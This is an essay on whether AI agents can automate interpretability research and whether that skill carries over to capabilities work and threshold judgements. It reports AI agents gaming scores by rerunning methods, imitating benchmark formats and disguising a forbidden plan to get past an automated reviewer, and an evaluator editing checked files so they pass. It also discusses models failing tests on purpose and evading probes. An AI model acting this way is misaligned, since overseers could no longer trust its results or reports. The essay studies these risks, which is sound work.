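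c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method closed half the gap to 1.0, and c is 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of c₁ × c₂ × c₃, so a method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third would score 0 overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

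On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

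Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between humans and agents, although it seems to favor the agents. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, whereas the agents could test an idea, see the result and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. This is less surprising given that the score is a geometric mean, so an untested idea scores zero if it fails to help on even one benchmark.

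The agents' figure is also the highest score among about 150 methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above the true value. The hidden benchmark shows that the gains were not all luck, but the margin over the human ideas is probably smaller than it looks.

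In a second comparison, which is more informative about autonomy, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Once people had defined the problem and the score, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no measurable difference to how well the agents did. But agents in both groups had read the same survey of published work, so they all had human ideas to draw on, and they often stayed close to that work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach.

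Some agents also tried to raise their scores by cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

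In another test, closer to what a developer would want, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that the agent reproduced Anthropic's alignment work.

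*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sakana AI system in which agents write competing programs and a single score is used to choose which to keep. Lange and colleagues used it, among other things, to improve a program for fine-tuning language models. Parts of interpretability research would also suit this method, such as work on sparse autoencoders, because one can measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations and how few features it uses. But neither measure shows whether people can understand the features or whether steering with them works.

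### Whole projects

The best evidence about complete projects comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. They had full internet access but couldn't look up the answers, because the papers weren't public. One of the original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as if for the conference.

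Both questions were closely related to interpretability, though not strictly about it. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike the data it received before. For that question, the agent looked for warning signs inside the model.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. NeurIPS also rejects papers by professional researchers, but these scores were well below what acceptance requires.

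The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. Most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. They began with ideas much like the original authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had another copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and they responded mainly by adding caveats. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few internal signals without success and concluded that no internal signal would work, a conclusion that reviewer Viet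 Nguyen called "a huge leap".

The agents did produce some minor findings that interested the reviewers. One, about emergent misalignment, was that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

The sample is small, with only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

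The open-ended projects that Bai and colleagues examined do concern interpretability, and they show similar lapses. One agent claimed to have found the circuit a model uses to handle unanswerable questions. In its own results, disabling this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen components, so there was little reason to think the circuit was special. In another project, on how models process instructions in different languages, an agent presented a figure from a single translation task as if it summarised all the tasks.

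Other reports are more favourable. *Mechanist* presents four case studies of its system of cooperating agents. Lange and colleagues used an early version of their system to help produce a paper that was accepted at a conference on artificial life after limited human editing and checking. But case studies that developers select are weak evidence of how often a system fails, and people still did some of the work on the conference paper.

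So far, agents have not shown that they can do interpretability research at a professional level if that includes choosing the questions and defending the answers. They are much closer to that level when running assigned experiments or improving a method that someone else can score, and they could already do a good part of a junior researcher's work.

### The case for training against downstream tasks

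There is an argument that agents are closer to automating interpretability research than these failures suggest. Agents do well when their work is scored, so developers should find a way to score interpretability work. Explanations are hard to score directly, but developers can score how useful an explanation is for another task, known as a downstream task.

Suppose that an agent invents an interpretability method, I. First, the method analyses a model without knowing what anyone will use the analysis for. A second agent then receives a set of tasks that the inventor has never seen. It might have to predict which training example would improve the model most, or how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. It attempts each task with and without the analysis, and the method's score is

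R(I) = the average over tasks t of Rₜ(performance gained, computation saved).

People can find the right answers by brute force, for instance by training on each example, which takes a lot of compute but has to be done only once. The inventing agent tries to raise R, much as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment tried to raise their benchmark scores. Because the tasks are new and varied, a trick that works on only one of them raises R very little. To do well on all of them, a method has to capture something general about how the model works.

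The argument depends on AI already performing about as well as a leading developer's research scientists on well-defined tasks that take a person a month. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed do not rule this out, because their questions were open-ended. But it is a large assumption, and AI that met it would probably have reached OpenAI's High level before it improved any interpretability method.

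Even with such AI, the score might not favour interpretability. The plan needs tasks on which looking inside a model beats studying its behaviour, and in *AuditBench* the tools for studying behaviour did best. The formula also rewards saving computation, so an analysis that takes a lot of computation once but is useful many times could plausibly still win, if researchers find the right tasks.

A method could also score well without helping anyone understand the model. For example, it might use many small networks that each accurately predict one kind of behaviour for reasons nobody can follow. That might be enough for a developer who only wanted a warning system. But it would be a poor substitute for the explanation of emergent misalignment, which helped people understand why training a model on bad advice about cars leads it to talk about robbing banks.

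The most serious objection is that the questions safety researchers care about most have no known answers to check results against. Nobody has a set of advanced models known to pursue secret long-term goals and a matching set known not to. A method that makes accurate predictions about short texts may miss a goal that a model pursues over weeks. Having another AI judge the answers doesn't solve this, because an agent under pressure to score well will learn the judge's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has the same limit, since an agent has nothing to aim at when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

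*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could lead a developer to believe wrongly that its next model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and agents may make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other agents notice. The replication with the −4.2% result is a small example of such an error, although rerunning the code was enough to catch it.

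Interpretability has an advantage here because people can test many of its claims by intervening on the model, and AI can help check them. Bai and colleagues' automated evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified in the 30 projects, plus 51 that the reviewers had missed. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

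Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI reviewers to score whole projects. The reviewers in their study pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later found, and an AI that could reliably tell good research from bad would provide a powerful training signal. But both papers in the study were poor, so the reviewers might have rejected any paper.

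## Whether interpretability skill and findings also advance AI capabilities

Current agents cannot carry an interpretability project all the way to a defensible finding. According to premise 2, an agent that could do so could also do other AI research about equally well. This is a claim about carry-over of skill, the degree to which an agent that can do interpretability research can also do research that makes AI stronger. It differs from carry-over of findings, the degree to which the agent's results make AI stronger, whoever uses them.

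An agent can have the skill to advance capabilities without producing findings that do, and vice versa. An agent able to redesign a training run might spend all its time labelling features that nobody uses to improve a model. One that couldn't redesign a training run might discover something about how models recall earlier text that engineers elsewhere might turn into a better architecture. Skill matters most for the substitution tests, and findings matter most for the rate tests.

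### Comparing the work part by part

Most research on making models stronger falls into three areas. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that scored well. Architecture research looks for better ways to arrange a network's components. The table below lists the parts of an interpretability project, with examples based on OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, and their nearest counterparts in these areas.

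| Part of the work | In an interpretability project | In research on stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Training an autoencoder on a model's activations | Pre-training a small language model |
| Debugging | Finding out why steering makes answers incoherent | Finding out why a reinforcement learning run has stopped improving |
| Running jobs | Steering with 1,000 features in separate short runs | Keeping one run going on thousands of chips |
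| Experimental design | Comparing a chosen feature with random ones | Comparing two architectures of equal size on the same data |
| Choice of question | Suspecting that a few features explain a behaviour | Guessing which improvements will survive in much larger models |
| Judging an explanation | Deciding whether "toxic persona" is the right account | Often unnecessary, since a better score may be enough |

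Training code carries over most directly to capabilities work. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Some features in an autoencoder can go "dead", meaning they stop responding to any input, so the team added a small corrective term to the training loss. They also filtered out extremely large activations, which often occurred on the first token of a text and made training unstable. People who train language models face similar problems, and an agent that can diagnose them in an autoencoder could use the same skill when training a language model.

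Debugging and experimental design carry over nearly as well. The code differs, but in both fields a program can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Both also use controls to rule out other explanations for a result.

Interpretability and capabilities research overlap less in the skills needed to run jobs. If one of 1,000 short steering runs crashes, the other 999 can continue. Pre-training a leading model is a single job that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can stall the rest. Large-scale reinforcement learning is also hard to run because the system has to generate and score many attempts between updates. An agent could finish hundreds of interpretability projects without encountering these problems.

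Choosing a research question depends on knowing the field. A researcher who is good at judging which features might explain a behaviour may be bad at predicting which training methods will still work in a model a thousand times larger.

### How closely abilities move together

This comparison makes it plausible that the skills overlap, but one needs measurements to know whether AI models acquire them together. Researchers have measured something similar for safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know which of these benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined them into one number for each model:

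capabilities score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Each b is the model's score on one benchmark, rescaled so that all the benchmarks have the same average and spread. The weights, w, come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

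Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 82% for a test of ethical knowledge, 81% for a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and 89% for a reading test used in research on supervising advanced AI. The average correlation between the ordinary benchmarks was 67.5%. For resistance to sycophancy, however, the correlation was −67%, because more capable models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer.

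These results made Ren and colleagues wary of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in its models as progress on safety. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track general ability, though they tentatively suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are more likely to track it than tests of a model's behavioural tendencies. Interpretability research requires a lot of knowledge and reasoning, so skill at it would probably rise with general ability. This is a guess, because the benchmarks tested how models answer questions and behave in set scenarios, not whether they can do research.

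Even a perfect correlation would not establish premise 2, which requires similar levels of success at both kinds of project. Suppose three models complete 30%, 40% and 50% of a set of interpretability projects, but only 3%, 4% and 5% of a set of pre-training projects. The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 100%, yet the best model is ten times as likely to succeed at an interpretability project as at a pre-training project. The correlation also reflects how developers made the models, mostly by improving many abilities at once. Someone who set out to build a specialist might get a different pattern.

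Experiments with agents in 2026 provide more direct but limited evidence. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods that were judged by a fixed score, and the best of these beat the methods of human safety researchers. But reviewers rejected the same model's papers on open-ended questions related to interpretability. Devising a training method is similar work whether the goal is honesty or better mathematics, so this model was arguably closer to professional level in capabilities research than in interpretability. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in budget, length and standard of success. A better test would give the same agents projects from both fields that take human experts the same amount of time.

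### Small experiments, scarce chips and missing scores

One objection to premise 2 is that interpretability experiments are often small and cheap, whereas training a leading model takes scarce chips and large-scale engineering. So an agent could be an excellent interpretability researcher and still contribute little to building a stronger model.

But capabilities research often starts small too. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) tested a new architecture, H3, on models with about 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before moving up to 2.7 billion. An agent that can run a careful small experiment in interpretability could probably have done much of the early work on H3. It might still be unable to tell which small-scale results will hold up in a leading model, and it would not have learned this from its interpretability work.

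A chip shortage also limits how much an agent can speed up progress, but not what it can do, so the objection applies more strongly to rate tests than to substitution tests.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds that make a similar distinction. A developer reaches the lower one when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research and engineering more than laying off half of the people who do that work. This work includes machine learning experiments, so interpretability agents could help a developer reach the threshold even if their experiments were cheap.

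The other threshold requires agents that can rapidly improve AI, for example within a year, until it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of tens of millions of deaths. They must do this with help from only a few people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues note that AI may never reach this threshold if better software alone cannot produce such rapid gains. Skill at small experiments would therefore matter much less for this threshold, unless the resulting improvements still worked in far more powerful models.

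Another objection is that explanations are harder to score than losses. A pre-training researcher can see whether a change lowered the loss, but an interpretability researcher has to decide whether an explanation is true. The two jobs therefore require different judgement, so an agent trained to lower a loss may be poor at interpretability.

This is a good reason not to expect a strong capabilities researcher to be a strong interpretability researcher. But the inference in premise 2 goes the other way, from interpretability skill to capabilities skill. An agent that could write training code, design controls and defend an explanation without a score to guide it could probably also handle the many capabilities tasks that do have a score. On this view, an agent that can do whole interpretability projects is likely to arrive after agents already useful for building stronger AI. An agent that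 only describes features needs none of these skills, so we can infer little about it from premise 2.

### Could a model be good at interpretability alone?

If a developer could separate the skills, premise 2 would be false for at least some agents. The developer could try training the agent only on interpretability, restricting its tools, or removing its knowledge of how to build stronger models.

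The simplest option is narrow training, in which a developer rewards an agent only for finding features, tracing circuits and testing explanations. But the agent would almost certainly start as a general language model that can already write training code, and rewarding interpretability work does not by itself remove that skill.

Narrow training can also have wider effects. Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an added signal to stop Qwen models from repeating themselves endlessly, and two of the three models scored more than five points higher on a set of mathematics problems as a result. Practice at interpretability involves much more of the general work of research than that training did, so it could easily make an agent better at capabilities research too.

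A developer could avoid this by training a small model from scratch for one task, such as describing features. It might really be narrow, but it could not choose a question or fix a broken experiment, so it would not be the autonomous researcher that premise 2 is about.

Restricting the agent's tools works better in practice. The developer could let it examine a finished model, search a ready-made dictionary of features and steer the model, but not start a training run. This would be enough for many tasks, though not for a project like OpenAI's, which needed new training runs. The restrictions apply only in that setting, so the model behind the agent would still have the abilities that most capability thresholds are about when given ordinary tools.

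Removing knowledge is the only one of the three that aims to change the ability itself, but it is hard to decide what to remove. To train an autoencoder or trace a circuit, an agent needs to know things like how to choose a learning rate, what makes training unstable and how attention works. The same knowledge is useful for building a stronger model. A developer might do better to remove more specialised knowledge, such as how to coordinate thousands of chips or design rewards for reinforcement learning. It could also keep its own unpublished training methods out of the agent's training data.

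The removal might not last, since an agent with internet access could look up much of what it lacked. Preventing a model from learning something is also hard. One technique is gradient surgery. Each training example produces a gradient, the direction in which training will adjust the model's parameters, and gradient surgery subtracts the part that corresponds to an unwanted concept. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, warns in its statement *intentional design* that this will eventually fail if the data requires the concept, because the model will find a new way to represent it. Interpretability projects would keep requiring general research skills, so an agent trained on them might well relearn some of what the developer had tried to keep out.

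A developer could check whether any of these methods worked by testing the agent on matched projects from both fields before and after using the method. A successful method would lower the agent's performance on the capabilities projects and leave its performance on the interpretability projects almost unchanged. The developer should then give the agent textbooks, ordinary tools and a little extra training to check that the lost ability does not quickly return. Until someone demonstrates this with an agent that can do whole projects, it is safer to assume that much of an agent's interpretability skill carries over to capabilities research.

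### The debate about publishing findings

Interpretability researchers worried that their findings could also advance AI capabilities even before they had capable agents. In 2023 they debated whether their results might help others build stronger AI faster than they helped anyone make it safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the arguments for and against publishing and collected opinions from people in the field. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to work out the steps of a network's computation.

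Interpretability research could advance capabilities because systems are easier to improve once people understand them. Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, wanted a large interpretability community that shared its research only among its members and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. A researcher who signed as Lucius thought that really understanding a language model would mean being able to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. He expected that much insight to bring a high risk of massive capability gains.

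Lucius also thought interpretability had not yet helped capabilities much because it was still very bad. According to the post, a finding's value for capabilities is likely to be roughly proportional to its value for alignment. If so, the lack of capability gains so far is not reassuring, because such gains would arrive along with the safety benefits.

Others doubted that interpretability and capabilities were so closely tied. Stephen Casper pointed out that many ways of making a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task. One commenter argued that many people were already trying hard to get more out of training, so research with another purpose was unlikely to succeed where they had failed. Another defended publication even if it did speed up AI. They would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with everyone able to look inside their models, than have six more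 months without such tools.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that what people chose to study mattered more than what they published. He thought a project was probably not worth doing if publishing its results would be harmful. The post itself recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers initially share work with high potential to advance capabilities only with a small trusted group, and publish the rest widely.

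Differential publishing assumes that the people who make a discovery can keep it from those who would use it to build stronger models. That assumption would fail for an interpretability agent at a large AI company, because the company is already building such models and would have the agent's findings whether or not anyone published them. Agents could also produce far more findings than human researchers do. Even in 2023, commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company.

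### What interpretability contributed to architectures

The best-known case is H3. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so their work only slightly more than doubles, but they were worse at modelling language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to find out why.

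Fu and colleagues drew on an Anthropic interpretability study of induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The Anthropic researchers had argued that this copying accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input. Fu and colleagues therefore tested models on two artificial tasks. In one, a model had to recall the token that came after a special marker. In the other, it saw a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and had to answer 2, which had followed the first "a".

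Small models with attention scored 100% on the marker task, but two existing kinds of state space model scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs were poor at remembering a token that followed a particular event and at comparing tokens across a text. H3 adds a short-term memory of recent tokens, a longer memory that can hold a value, and multiplications that compare both memories with the current token. It scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on the other task.

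They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary text and measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The Transformer scored 20.6. The table shows the results for H3 and for gated state spaces, an earlier design, each with and without two attention layers.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
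|---|---|---|
| Gated state spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues measured a real gain. H3 by itself came much closer to the Transformer than the earlier design had, and with two attention layers it beat the Transformer by one point. But the earlier design also beat the Transformer when it had two attention layers, and the H3 hybrid was only 0.2 points better than that. Most of the H3 hybrid's lead over the Transformer therefore came from combining state spaces with attention, which owes less to the research on induction heads. Part of H3's speed came from a separate method for running it efficiently on existing chips.

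The paper on Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, gives interpretability even more credit. It says the work "would not have been possible without" several sources of inspiration, including research on how Transformers work internally. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 and Hyena, treats the two papers as proof that better understanding can lead to better capabilities, but says they are unlikely to shorten AI timelines much. A commenter replied that they knew of no advance crediting interpretability that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. They cautioned, however, that so few capability advances last that each failure is weak evidence, and that one success could matter a great deal.

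*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, makes a stronger and broader claim than the one about H3. It credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models. Its examples include research on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a model's attention despite carrying little meaning. The essay concedes that much of this work was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, but it does not separate the contribution of the analysis from that of the trial and error. If such informal analysis counts as interpretability, the field has helped capabilities more than the argument about H3 suggests.

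### Using interpretability to guide training

More recent projects use interpretability during training instead of waiting for a finding to inspire an architecture. Deng and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They started with a fault in which Qwen models suddenly switch into the wrong language, often Chinese. The autoencoder's feature for Chinese became more active in the tokens just before the switch, and weakening it made switches rarer. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

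total loss = ordinary loss + λ × excess activity of the Chinese feature

The penalty applies to text in other languages, and only when the feature is more active than usual for that language. λ sets the penalty's strength. In one comparison, the share of answers that switched into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a small model and from 0.96% to 0.66% in a larger one.

That is a measured improvement in reliability, but the effect on other abilities was mixed. In another run, the larger model gained 2.4 points on a coding benchmark but lost 2.1 points on a test of general knowledge and 2.9 points on a test of common sense.

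Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce endless repetition. The model seldom repeats itself this way in ordinary attempts. They therefore steered one of its several attempts at each task towards repetition, so that the model could learn to avoid it. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

In the largest model, scores on a set of multilingual mathematics problems also rose, from 77.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 82.4 with the steered attempts, perhaps because fewer answers got stuck before reaching a result. This is the clearest measured capability gain among these cases, but other scores fell, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the method does not consistently improve general capability.

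They had first tried the opposite approach, steering models towards better answers so that the models could learn from their own successes. This failed because steering could not produce correct reasoning over many steps and sometimes made the text less fluent. Steering with known features helped to cause a specific fault so that it could be trained away, but it did not give the model a skill it lacked.

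Interpretability can also help choose training data. Deng and colleagues identified features related to safety, had a language model write examples for them, and kept only the examples that activated the intended features. Training on 4,000 of these plus 4,000 existing safety examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%. Using 8,000 existing examples alone gave 71.75%, and it took 120,000 to reach 78.75%.

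A method that gets nearly the same result from one fifteenth of the data would be valuable for capabilities too, and the team suggests using it in other kinds of training. So far, the gain is in safety. The model scored 77.0% on school mathematics after the feature-guided training, compared with 73.7% after training on 8,000 existing safety examples and 79.0% with no safety training. The method reduced the drop in mathematics scores from safety training, but did not make the model better at mathematics than it was without that training.

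*Features as Rewards* (2026) makes a more ambitious use of interpretability, as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. For open-ended tasks, developers usually ask another language model to judge, which can be slow and unreliable. The paper instead uses a probe, a small program that reads a property such as likely falsehood from the model's activations, and rewards the model according to the reading. It applies this method to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and only suggests that the method could help to design models with other desirable capabilities. If that is correct, the method could matter more than H3, because agents are weakest at work that can't be scored automatically.

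Goodfire wants to go further and control what a model learns from each piece of data. It plans to use interpretability tools to predict what the model would learn by default, then intervene so that it learns something else. The capability benefit of this research programme is still only a hope.

The gains measured so far, such as a few points on a mathematics benchmark or less frequent switching into Chinese, are far smaller than the rate tests require. In Anthropic's illustrative example, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow by a factor of 27 a year instead of 3. If interpretability findings were the only source of the extra progress, they would have to contribute a factor of nine every year.

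The plan to train interpretability agents on downstream tasks could increase the carry-over to capabilities, since one of those tasks is to predict which training example would improve a model most. A good method for this would be both an interpretability discovery and a tool for building stronger models more cheaply. Research aimed narrowly at deception or hidden goals would probably advance capabilities less. In the discussion of H3, one commenter recommended such targeted work for this reason, while another replied that broad research is more likely to reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

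Using interpretability in training may also make it less useful for safety. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum discussion from February 2026, concerns the objection that training a model against an interpretability technique eventually makes the technique less reliable. If a developer rewards a model whenever a probe detects no falsehood, the model can learn either to tell the truth or to represent falsehoods in a way that the probe misses. One participant replied that connecting interpretability to a model's rewards could still be very helpful for safety in some kinds of AI system. Deng and colleagues could check their results by counting actual switches into Chinese, which became rarer. A developer who trained against signs of deception would have no such simple count, and might lose a warning signal and get a model that only appeared more honest.

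## How a crossing is judged, and where an interpretability agent would fall

Even if much of an agent's interpretability skill carries over to capabilities research, someone still has to decide whether a model, or a company's recent progress, has crossed a threshold. Developers and outside evaluators have mostly relied on four kinds of evidence: performance on research tasks, staff estimates, the share of research that AI leads, and how fast benchmark scores rise. An agent that did only interpretability would show up clearly in some of this evidence but not at all in the rest.

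### Research tasks

A task suite is a set of research and engineering problems with a scoring program, which a developer runs on a model before releasing it. Suites are most useful for showing that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. A model that fails at four-hour tasks can't replace an employee whose projects take months, but passing doesn't show that it can, because the employee's job is longer and vaguer than anything in the suite.

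Anthropic ran into this limit with two models in a row. It had trouble ruling out AI R&D-4, its old entry-level threshold, for Claude Opus 4.6, and had already reported the same trouble in the system card (the report it publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5. A forum post by wunan quotes a critic who noted that all the AI research test suites in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation, meaning the model solved nearly everything in them. The critic saw very little evidence in the card against an imminent acceleration of research.

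METR had a similar objection to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, relying partly on unpublished task suites and its own monitoring for acceleration. METR had access to some of the non-public material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

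Low scores can also mislead if a model recognises a test and fails on purpose. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists as limitations that those abilities might be stronger than it believes, and that the models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

A task suite covers safety research only if its designers include safety research tasks. They easily could, since *SAEScientist-Bench* already scores one piece of interpretability work automatically. A developer would need both interpretability and pre-training tasks to find out which kind of agent it had, because interpretability tasks alone would reveal little about an agent's skill at pre-training, and pre-training tasks alone would miss an agent that excels at interpretability.

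### Staff estimates and code counts

Developers also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In the system card that wunan's critic discussed, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

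METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees answered with little effort, and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. A participant in wunan's discussion pointed to an earlier METR experiment in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but a line of code may not be worth the same from one year to the next. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate the change in a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output. He had to assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it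 used to be, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

The gains shrink again when research output turns into AI progress. Under the made-up square-root rule used earlier to explain Anthropic's rate test, even a real twelvefold rise in research work across the whole staff would make overall progress only about 2.2 times as fast, because computing power would keep growing at its old rate.

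Polls and code counts include safety research when safety researchers answer the polls or merge code. If an interpretability team became 12 times as productive, the average would rise even if none of its findings made the next model stronger. These figures are therefore a fair measure of how much AI helps researchers, which is what OpenAI's High threshold concerns, but a poor measure for a rate test.

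### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. In early 2026 the share was close to zero. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, it was about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of the year.

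This figure comes closer than a poll to a substitution test, because it concerns work that AI does in place of people. But it doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. If Claude led a quarter of the projects and took as long as people had, the share would be 25% and the pace of progress would not have changed.

The share also depends on which research the company counts. Suppose interpretability makes up 5% of a company's research, and agents lead all of it and nothing else. AI then leads 5% of the total if the company counts all research, but none if it counts only work on stronger models. A company could therefore report a rising share while handing over only safety work, or report no change while handing over its entire interpretability programme. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, so it covers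 both kinds of work.

### The slope of a capability index

The rate tests need a measure of how quickly models improve, and single benchmarks are bad at this because models soon solve most of the problems in them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a curve:

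expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1 and the model is 2 points above the difficulty, it should score about 88%. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no benchmark was run on both.

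Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To measure acceleration, one plots the capability of each leading model against its date and fits a line before and after some point:

acceleration = slope after / slope before

If models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, the acceleration is 1.9.

Safety research affects this slope only through its effect on capabilities. An interpretability agent could find a hidden goal in every model Anthropic trained, and the slope would stay the same unless removing those goals also raised benchmark scores. The agent could even lower the slope by using chips that capabilities researchers would otherwise have used.

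### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure research acceleration from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers on the study between 12 August and 29 October. The researchers worked inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

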